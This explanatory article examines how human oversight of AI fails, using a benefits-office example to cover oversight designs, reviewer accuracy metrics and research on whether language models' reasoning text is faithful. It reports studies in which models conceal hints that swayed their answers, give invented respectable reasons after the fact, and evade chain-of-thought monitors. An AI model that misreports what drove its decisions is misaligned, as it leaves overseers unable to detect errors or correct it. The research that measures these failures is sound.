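# How human oversight of AI fails: opaque reasoning, acceptance of wrong justifications, and diluted responsibility

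## What is a human in the loop supposed to do, and in what ways can that fail?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch an AI system and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Some of this work is done by doctors, judges, loan officers and welfare officials. Lawmakers in the European Union and elsewhere require it for the use of certain systems, and *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 policy documents that prescribe it. The best-known form puts a *human in the loop*, a person who must review, choose or approve before the system's output takes effect. An *overseer* is anyone whose job is to detect and correct the system's errors, and a *reviewer* is an overseer who approves single outputs.

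A welfare office might use an AI system to decide benefit claims. The software processes the claimant's forms, payslips and bank records and recommends granting or refusing the claim. A caseworker opens the file and sees the recommendation, perhaps with a score or a paragraph of reasons. She approves it or *overrides* it, meaning she rejects or changes it. The office sends the claimant a decision letter only after she has done so.

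The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a system of this kind as an example in its 2025 briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. Some claims need a person, such as those where the income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or where the claimant suffers a hardship that no document shows. Ideally the software passes these claims to the caseworker, but the EDPS warns against counting on it, because a system can register high uncertainty and still continue processing a claim if nobody built a way to hand it over. So the caseworker also has to find errors in unflagged files that look finished.

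*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, and intervenes. In the welfare office, this means seeing what the system did and judging whether it is right. The loop leaves out the duty to answer for the decision. Somebody has to do this because a family that loses its rent money will want somebody to explain the decision and put it right.

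### Stopping the machine, choosing the answer, sharing the work

How much the caseworker can do depends on where the designers placed her in the process. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies the possible arrangements using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that follows fixed rules but can pause, take an answer from an outside source, in this case the person, and continue with it. A pause counts as a *real query* only if the person's answer affects which outcomes remain possible.

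In *trivial monitoring*, the program makes no real queries to the person. She can press stop, which ends the program without an output, but she can't otherwise change the result. In an *endpoint action*, the program queries her exactly once, at the end, and her answer is the output. In an *involved interaction*, it queries her more than once, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and the work passes back and forth. (In computability theory, these are a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction.) Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the three types with a route planner, where the driver can accept or reject a single route, pick from several, or work with the planner from the first choice of where and when to travel.

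The welfare office could adopt any of these arrangements. A caseworker who can only release or block a refusal is a trivial monitor. If she chooses from a list (grant, grant in part, refuse, request more documents), she is taking an endpoint action. If the program stops so she can decide whether a one-off gift counts as income, and stops again so she can decide whether the flatmate is a partner, she is involved throughout.

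Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because every real query reveals something about what the program is doing at that point, which breaks one large black box into several small ones. They acknowledge that a longer chain of exchanges makes it harder to say whose contribution settled the outcome, and that many small questions can add up to very little influence. The theory also treats the person as a fixed source of answers, which people are not. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one list of 2²⁰ (about a million) options, but no caseworker can choose from a list that long. Designers can therefore use the classification to see what a setup permits, but not to predict what a tired person will do in it.

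Another way to classify oversight is by how far the human is from each individual decision. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human *on the loop* monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, while a human *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate.

The human's role can also be smaller in practice than it was designed to be. In 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, so their role was formally an endpoint action. The EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool, and it uses Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for such cases. Frequent agreement is weak evidence that the officers were deferring to the tool, though, since attentive officers would also agree most of the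 time with a tool that was usually right.

### What the person needs

Giving a person a place in the process is not enough to make oversight effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and propose four conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a person to do that reliably.

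The caseworker needs *epistemic access*, which means understanding the software and her situation well enough to know what the software is doing, what could go wrong and which of her actions would help. She also needs *causal power*, the ability to change the outcome. A broken stop button doesn't give her that, and neither does an override that the office ignores by default. She needs *self-control*, the ability to settle on any course open to her and carry it through. A person who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lose it from boredom. Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could have the other three and use them to make the outcome worse.

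Human overseers sometimes lack causal power. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Sterz and colleagues argue that understanding, power and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If they are right, a caseworker without knowledge or power is a poor safeguard, and blaming her is unfair. She may still be convenient as a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for an operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that each condition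 comes in degrees, and that their conceptual account leaves open how much of each is enough for a given job.

### An old idea with an old objection

Engineers and soldiers put people in loops long before language models existed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the role to several fields, including aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm, autonomous weapons, where they must authorise consequential actions, and machine learning, where their responses become material for further training. Someone who approves the steps of an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little direction, may now do all of these at once.

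The classic objection comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants, with examples from the flight deck. The paper describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Automation makes the operator worse at both. Skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen is out of practice when an emergency demands unusual skill.

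Operators also struggle with monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that when very little happens, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms can replace human monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

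A fatal crash in March 2018 fits her description closely. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed. Chiodo and colleagues, who draw on the American accident investigation, class the arrangement as trivial monitoring. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without the driver having to do anything. Its software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but first warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down for the previous six seconds.

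The half-hour limit does not apply neatly to a caseworker, who has a new file every few minutes and for whom only the errors are rare. Another of Bainbridge's points applies much better. The office installed the computer because it believed the computer would decide better or faster than people, and now a caseworker has to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear by what standard the caseworker should reject one.

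Researchers disagree about how far experience has borne out the pessimism. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions that policies assign to them. Sterz and colleagues call the research mixed and point to cases in which operators caught a system's errors. Mitchell and colleagues agree with Green and also argue that long use of AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one permission prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their work is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own reports.

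### Three breaks in the chain

Seeing, judging and answering can each fail separately, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Seeing fails when the overseer misreads a system with *opacity*, meaning she cannot tell how it reached its output. A refusal based on a real gap in the claimant's records looks the same on the caseworker's screen as one based on a misread payslip. Many language models also write *reasoning text* (also called chain of thought), a step-by-step passage before the answer, and an overseer may take it for a record of how the model reached that answer. Whether it deserves that trust depends on its *faithfulness*, the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the output. A caseworker who trusts an unfaithful explanation has no reason to suspect that she lacks epistemic access.

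Judging fails through *induced acceptance* when the reviewer approves a wrong output because of how someone or something has presented or justified it. This can happen even when the file contains everything she needs to detect the error. For example, the payslip may contradict the recommendation, but she approves the recommendation because its *justification* (the reasons offered to her, whether or not they produced the output) is fluent and cites the correct regulation.

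*Automation bias* is a person's tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. It can lead to *overreliance*, which is following an AI system's advice when it is wrong. Overreliance has other causes too, such as haste or ignorance. When the cause is a persuasive justification, it is *induced acceptance*. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is most likely with systems that work well, where it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. If nothing bad happens for a while, this habit becomes what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

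A human in the loop is supposed to answer for the decision, and this fails when accountability is diffused. *Accountability* means that an actor must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In *diffused accountability*, so many contributors share responsibility that nobody can make any one of them answer for the result. In the welfare office, one company trained the model, another supplied the data, a ministry wrote the rules, a manager chose the threshold for refusal, and the caseworker confirmed the decision, so each can blame the others with some justification.

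Gaube and colleagues worked through the oversight of a hiring system on paper and found a risk of diffused responsibility even with only two designated overseers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a case with higher stakes, in which a ration shop denied food under Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme, and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility.

This failure can also affect the other two, though it is unclear whether it makes them better or worse. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who feel accountable may pay closer attention. But they also suggest that a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a suspicious output through if she doubts that she could explain herself well.

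Oversight fails for many other reasons. For example, a caseworker with forty seconds per file will miss errors however transparent the system is. The taxonomy of Chiodo and colleagues has five families of failure: faults in the machine, the workflow, the interface and the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws.

### Counting what a reviewer catches

Managers who want to know whether review works tend to have one number at hand, the share of outputs that reviewers override. Suppose the system decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 of them wrong. One reviewer approves everything. Another rejects 40 of the wrong outputs and, by mistake, 19 of the right ones. A third rejects 59 files at random, of which about 3 will happen to be wrong, since 5% of all files are. If every claim is a plain yes or no, so that an override reverses the decision, the results are these:

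| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tells most errors apart | 59 | 40 | 19 | 29 |
| Overrides at random | 59 | about 3 | about 56 | about 103 |

The first reviewer always agrees with the AI and so adds nothing. The other two both override it 5.9% of the time, but one removes two-fifths of the errors while the other doubles them, so you can't tell from the override rate which one is helping.

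*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the reviewer's effect on accuracy. The AI's accuracy is the share of outputs that the reviewer rightly accepts plus the share she wrongly overrides. Final accuracy is the share she rightly accepts plus the share she rightly overrides. Subtracting the first from the second leaves correct overrides minus wrong ones, which is the reviewer's contribution. For the second reviewer that is 40 − 19 = 21, which raises accuracy from 95% to 97.1%. For the random one it is about 3 − 56 = −53, which lowers accuracy to 89.7%. A reviewer can therefore miss 10 errors, spoil 19 good decisions and still improve accuracy.

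Psychologists would describe the same facts using signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that she rejects. Her sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The discerning reviewer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so her d′ is about 2.9. The random reviewer has a rate of 5.9% on both, so her d′ is zero. For the reviewer who approves everything, both rates are zero and d′ is undefined, so we cannot tell from her record whether she would have known a wrong output from a right one.

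The theory separates sensitivity from the *criterion*, the amount of evidence a reviewer demands before she objects. A lower criterion catches more errors but raises more false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) illustrates how steep this trade-off can be, but its overseers were language models, so the figures may not hold for people. Giving the overseers a detailed trace of the steps behind an answer cut the share of flawed items they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised false alarms on correct items from 39% to 60%. Among 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the trace is worthwhile only if a miss does at least about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. That might be true in a welfare office, if a miss is a wrongful refusal and a false alarm only means that a colleague looks at the file again.

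All these figures depend on knowing which 50 outputs were wrong, which a working office does not know. It can plant files with known errors and see whether reviewers catch them, a method Mitchell and colleagues list as "canaries". Or it can have someone decide a sample of files afresh. Rechecking the 59 overrides would distinguish the discerning reviewer, with 40 justified, from the random one, with about 3, but would not reveal the errors either had missed. For that, the office must also recheck approvals. A sample of 100 approved files would contain on average one error after the discerning reviewer and five after either of the others.

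This takes time and money. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes the choice facing those who must verify that oversight meets legal requirements. They can use checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, or empirical tests across the many settings where people oversee AI, which take a lot of resources. All three reviewers in the example would pass a checklist that required only that a person with the power to override had looked at every file.

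## Does an AI's explanation show how it reached its answer?

A caseworker who wants to know why software recommended a refusal can face three obstacles. Burrell (2016) distinguished them in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, an article about systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. The first is secrecy, when a company or state deliberately hides how the system works. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, which can keep the caseworker from understanding the system even if she is able to inspect it. The third comes from machine learning itself. The systems are so large, and reach their results in a way so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert with access may not understand how they reached a result.

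The welfare office could end the secrecy by writing a contract that requires the vendor to disclose the code, the data and the reasoning text, though vendors often withhold the reasoning text. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues what vendors documented as of May 2026, reports that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning text and the text's length, but not the text itself. Anthropic had settings for showing the full text or a summary, but some models, including Fable and Mythos, showed neither by default.

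Training would cure the lack of knowledge, or the office could hire a specialist to examine the system on the caseworker's behalf.

Neither does much about the last obstacle. Anyone can download the language model DeepSeek-R1 and inspect its 671 billion numbers, but even an engineer who knows exactly how the program multiplies them can't tell from reading them why it would refuse a particular claim. A short account in ordinary language of what drove the result could help the caseworker. Language models readily write such accounts, but the accounts aren't necessarily accurate.

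### Plausible and faithful

An explanation can be *plausible*, meaning that it convinces its reader, without being faithful. Suppose the software refuses a claim because of the claimant's postcode, having learned from old files in which that district had many refusals, but writes that the claimant's income is 50 euros over the limit. The payslips confirm the figure, and it is a valid ground for refusal, but the caseworker is now wrong about why the software refused the claim. The software may also refuse the next claimant from the district, even if his income is 50 euros under the limit, and give a different reason.

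Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. They set four requirements. Each step must matter, so a step fails if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion must depend on the steps and not on something else. The explanation must be complete, naming every critical cause but not necessarily every internal computation. Finally, the steps should be sound, meaning logically or legally correct. Barez and colleagues waver on soundness, which is reasonable because a faithful record of bad reasoning would be unsound.

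The explanation about income fails on dependence and completeness. To discover this, somebody would have to lower the income, leave the postcode unchanged, run the claim again and see whether it is still refused. The caseworker could not discover it by rereading the explanation.

AI researchers often assume, without checking, that a model's reasoning text is faithful to how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues sorted 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% built a method or a safety argument on that assumption. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. A language model did most of the sorting from excerpts, so the overall share is rough.

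### The hint test

Researchers usually don't know the true cause of an output, so they plant one and look for it in the explanation.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. He first recorded each model's answer to the plain question. Then he asked the question again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. He kept only the cases where the model switched to the hinted option. The hint very probably caused these switches, since nothing else had changed. The disclosure rate is the share of these cases in which the reasoning text acknowledged the hint.

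The test can show that an explanation misrepresents how the AI reached its answer, but it can't confirm that an explanation is accurate. An explanation that mentions the hint may still leave out other causes of the answer or include steps that didn't affect it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, on models that wrote reasoning text only when a prompt asked for it. In one version, they put worked examples before each question, with the options ordered so that the right answer in every example had the same letter. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the reasoning text never mentioned the pattern but gave arguments for whichever option the model had picked.

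Those models are now obsolete, and developers have since built *reasoning models*, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning text mentioned it about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Texts that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate a more faithful explanation.

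Young reused the six kinds of hint and got higher and much more varied figures. The five that added text to the question moved the answer to the hinted option in about a third of runs. When that happened, the reasoning text disclosed the hint 69.7% of the time overall, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model explained almost none of the difference. The kind of hint explained a good deal, and so did the way Young graded the texts, which he did twice:

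| What the hint claims | Disclosed (one AI judge) | Disclosed (phrase search, then three AI judges) |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

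The professor's row has the widest gap. The phrase search passed any text that contained words such as "the professor believes", while the single judge had to decide whether the text presented the answer as depending on the hint. A text can mention the professor in passing and then present the answer as independently derived. A reader will therefore nearly always learn that a professor was mentioned, but will learn only about half the time that the professor's view determined the answer. The models' ranking also depends on the grader. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of twelve with the single judge and first with the other method.

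Results for the same model differ just as much between studies. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 39% in Anthropic's study, 59% in one by Chua and Evans, and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes his higher figure than Anthropic's to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Cornish and Rogers gave the same model logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

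A model's disclosure rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the kind of hint, its wording and the grader. But the problem appears in every version of the test. Under Young's stricter grading, the best model left the decisive influence out of one text in ten, and DeepSeek-R1 left it out of one in four.

These percentages come from quiz questions and won't carry over to benefit claims, but the ranking of the hints is still useful to a welfare office. The two hints that the single judge found least often disclosed were an earlier answer and an expert's opinion. Case files are full of both, as previous refusals and supervisors' notes.

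Unfaithful reasoning text also appears when nobody has planted anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who asked models to make the same comparison in both directions. A model might answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Something other than the facts must have influenced at least one of those answers, whatever reasons the model gave for it.

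### Incomplete or unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, and any readable text has to leave most of them out.

The researchers first reproduced the bad result on three small models, where at least 80% of the texts failed the hint test for every model, task and kind of hint. They then ran other tests on the texts that had failed. One test replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had influenced it even though it never mentioned the hint. Another test made the model unlearn single reasoning steps and checked whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the texts that had failed the hint test passed one of these other tests.

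They also had each model write many reasoning texts for the same question and asked how likely it was that at least one mentioned the hint. For Google's gemma-3-4b-it and the professor hint, the probability was close to 90% with 16 attempts. They read this as a sign that the model usually omits the hint because it compresses its reasoning. The other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly increased the probability when the hint was in the metadata or the formatting.

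This does little to reassure someone who reads one explanation per file. If each explanation mentions the hint with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which reaches 90% when p is only about 13%. The test with the three dots is similarly limited, because it can show that the explanation influenced the answer but not that it mentions the main influence.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't prove the reasoning text unfaithful, and they don't claim that all such text is faithful. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous, which seems more important for oversight. If an overseer is looking for a hidden bias and the text leaves it out, the accuracy of the rest doesn't help her much.

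*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that training that improves one measure of faithfulness may not improve another. Vendors who advertise more faithful explanations should therefore have to tell buyers which test they used.

### What reaches the caseworker's screen

These figures all concern the reasoning text, which the caseworker may never see. Young searched for words connected with the hint in both the reasoning text and the final answer shown to the user. On average, they appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Counting words is a crude method, and short answers naturally leave things out. But if the vendor withholds the reasoning text, the caseworker sees only the final answer, which is less likely to mention what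 influenced the model.

She could ask the software for its reasons afterwards. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how models answer such questions. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. Then they inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning text that ruled him out, as if the model had written it. The sentence gave either a passable reason (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name) or a deranged one (hatred of humans). Across 50 such lists, the expected name appeared 56 to 93 percentage points less often, depending on the model and the reason.

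When the researchers asked why the name was missing, the models gave the planted reason in 14% to 71% of replies if it was passable, but in only 1% to 18% if it was deranged. In the other replies, they gave a more respectable reason, such as a focus on diversity of fields. The percentages are low estimates because Hao and colleagues counted disclosures strictly, and a planted sentence is not quite the same as one the model produced itself. Still, the reasoning text did steer the answer, and the models mostly failed to report this in their later explanations.

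### Right answers with wrong explanations

An explanation written after the fact can be wrong even when the answer is right, because the model produces the two separately and nothing ensures that they match. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, with rough entries such as "near 36 plus near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is correct and presumably common in the texts the model learned from, but the description left out much of what the model had done.

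The same thing can happen inside a single reasoning text. Arcuschin and colleagues documented cases in which a model wrote down a wrong intermediate result and later used the right one without comment. For example, a text gives the longest side of a right triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to calculate the perimeter. If the shorter sides are 5 and 12, using 16 would give 33, but the model answers 30. A model may also have several routes to the same result, so deleting a written step that is true and looks essential can leave the answer unchanged.

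In the reverse case, the explanation is faithful but the answer is wrong. If the software reads 1,400 on a payslip as 1,900, writes 1,900 in its reasoning text and refuses the claim for that reason, the text shows how it went wrong. Such an explanation is useful to a caseworker, who can find the error by comparing one figure with the payslip.

Reasoning that looks sound can also end in a conclusion that a reader would not expect. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested whether one AI model could read the reasoning texts of another, Gemma 27B, and predict whether each would end by recommending honesty or deception. Each text was cut off just before it revealed the decision. The predictions were right for about 97% of the texts that led to honesty but only about 53% of those that led to deception, which is close to guessing. The sample contained equal numbers of both, so about a third of the texts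 predicted to end in honesty actually ended in deception.

An explanation can still help the caseworker decide a single claim. If the payslips show an income over the limit, the refusal is right, however the software reached it. Barez and colleagues discuss a medical version of this argument, in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases it has seen and justifies it with textbook reasons. The doctor can check those reasons against the patient, but systematic errors, like the bias against a postcode, can stay hidden. So the caseworker can check the statements in an explanation, but she shouldn't assume they describe what the software did.

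Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes making such explanations testable by third parties. Every consequential decision should state the condition under which it would have gone the other way. "Refused because income exceeds the limit by 50 euros" would become "would have been granted at 51 euros less". The office can then rerun the software with the lower income, and if it still refuses, the stated reason was not the actual one. Lumbroso supports the proposal mainly with cases from his own work, which he presents as illustrations, not controlled evidence.

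Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Follow the Norm* that even an after-the-fact rationale can serve accountability, because whoever holds an actor to account judges the explanation it gives, not its internal processes. When they trained three models on examples of norm-breaking, the models' rationales shifted from safety to self-interest, so the rationales carried traces of the training data. But accountability among people works partly because someone can question officials and check what they say. Barez and colleagues make this point when they ask whether faithfulness is too strict a standard, given that people rationalise too. In critical fields, others can cross-examine people's accounts against documents, but software's explanations often aren't checked this way.

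### Why reasoning text is still worth reading

The best argument for reading a model's written reasoning is that the model may need it to solve hard problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, derive this from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer produces text in small pieces, and for each piece, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. The model can feed a late result back through the early layers only by writing it down as text, which it then reads when it produces the next piece. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through the text, much as a person needs paper to multiply two long numbers.

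Korbak and colleagues call this the *necessity* to think out loud. They distinguish it from a *propensity*, where the model tends to write out its reasoning but could manage without it. A model can probably assess a simple claim with one payslip without writing anything out, so the text may not contribute to the answer. For a claim with five sources of income over three periods, the model is more likely to write down intermediate totals, where a caseworker could find a mistake.

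Research partly supports the distinction. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites work on "performative" text, which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. Barez and colleagues point to experiments in which meaningless filler improved models' performance, so some of the benefit of reasoning text may come from the extra computation it allows rather than from the words.

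*Monitorability* means that a reader can use the reasoning text to tell whether a model is doing something dangerous or forbidden. The text doesn't have to be faithful throughout for this, as long as it reveals the misconduct. Korbak and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which automated readers of the reasoning text could catch misbehaviour more effectively than a check of the model's actions alone. The text sometimes contained a phrase as plain as "Let's hack".

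The argument from necessity implies only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, which may not include the part a reader needs. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families on tasks where the models did need the text. Finding an error in the reasoning text is therefore a good reason to override the answer, but finding none is a much weaker reason to approve it.

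Korbak and colleagues also warned that monitorability is fragile because it depends on how developers train and design their models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

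## What do overseers get wrong when they read AI output?

A reviewer can misread even an accurate explanation. Suppose the welfare software refuses a claim and writes a page of reasoning that adds up the claimant's wages, raises the possibility that her flatmate is a partner, mentions the bank records and concludes that her income is over the limit. The caseworker may mistake the *cause*, believing that the wages led to the refusal when the remark about the flatmate did. She may misjudge the *confidence*, treating an uncertain refusal as nearly certain because the page is long and confidently worded. Or she may be wrong about the *scope* of the checking, since the software may have looked at only one of the three months of bank records, and she may have read only its summary.

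### Wrong cause

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced later ones. To establish the right answers, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else and had the model write the target sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the deleted sentence counted as a cause. In symbols, sentence c is a cause of sentence t if

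M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

where q is the question, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ are the sentences so far, M is the sentence the model writes next, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The researchers made the model always choose its most probable continuation, so random variation could not explain a change. A second language model rated how similar the two versions were, and they kept only the clear cases.

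The reasoning texts came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had correctly solved 15 school maths problems. Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about these texts. Each question had a target sentence and four marked sentences from earlier in the text, exactly one of which was a cause of the target sentence. As a hint, participants saw how the target sentence would begin if that cause were missing.

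In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly distance. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the options are:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

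Option B looks right because it contains the 60 metres figure, but the correct answer is C, a filler sentence. Removing C made the model stop listing the facts one by one and begin "So first, maybe I should find" instead. When B was removed, the model still wrote the target sentence, presumably because the problem itself gives the 60 metres.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. That is 14 or 15 right answers out of 50 instead of 12 or 13. The best participant scored 48%, and people who spent longer on a question did no better. Agreement was not much of a guide either. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same option, and that option was right 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, but that can't be a share of 25 questions. Ten right answers make 40% and eleven make 44%.)

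Participants scored 20.9% on the texts from Qwen, which is worse than guessing, and 37.8% on those from DeepSeek. The Qwen score suggests that people's expectations misled them. Levy and colleagues print four questions on which the most popular answer was wrong, and in two of them the correct answer was a filler sentence. In one, the model works out the price of some glasses and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most people thought a sentence that calculated the discount had prompted this, but the cause was the opening words, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted those words, the model no longer asked whether the price was right and went straight to the total. A caseworker who sees "Wait" after a figure might reasonably but wrongly think that the model found something odd about the figure.

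The 29% calls for some caution because the deletion test uses a narrow notion of cause. Someone who picks B has correctly found a mention of the 60 metres, and B fails the test only because the number also appears elsewhere. Important facts in a benefit file often appear several times, so deleting any one mention might change nothing. The next sentence can also change without affecting the result, since James runs 540 metres a week whether or not the model lists the facts first.

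*Legibility is Not Interpretability* avoids this last problem by measuring a step's effect on the final answer. The researchers had small Qwen3 models finish a reasoning text 50 times from each point and measured the share of runs that reached the original answer. If the share jumped after a step, the step mattered. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake, and the two sentences look equally important to a reader. The first was about the problem setup, and the share did not move. The second was about the coordinates of a point, and the share rose from about 52% to 94%.

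The readers in this study were language models, not people. They picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best performance the data allowed. After special training, a model came close to that limit on texts that ended in a wrong answer but remained poor on texts that ended in a right one. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, since a reviewer mostly needs to find the decisive step when the answer is wrong, but people may not read as well as a specially trained model.

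The same study supports the criticism that Levy and colleagues used tasks that were too easy. The tasks came from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and texts on GSM8K were less likely than texts on competition maths to contain any decisive step. If a model would have reached the answer anyway, there are few decisive steps for a reader to find. Levy and colleagues expect their result to hold in other fields, but they did not test any.

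The participants were also lay readers from an online panel. Those with a background in science or engineering scored 28% and the others 30%, and people who already knew about reasoning text did no better than the rest. General education is therefore unlikely to fix the problem, but these results are weak evidence about how people who work with AI systems for a living would perform.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned over $50,000, and a tool that charted how the model used each fact. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the age of one in ten high earners with 38, the average age, which imitates a common way of filling gaps. The model then predicted high incomes at exactly 38, which the charts showed as a spike. Only four participants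 identified this fault. Three noticed that the data contained education twice in different forms, and one noticed that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing. Ten did see that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but the researchers had asked them about that directly.

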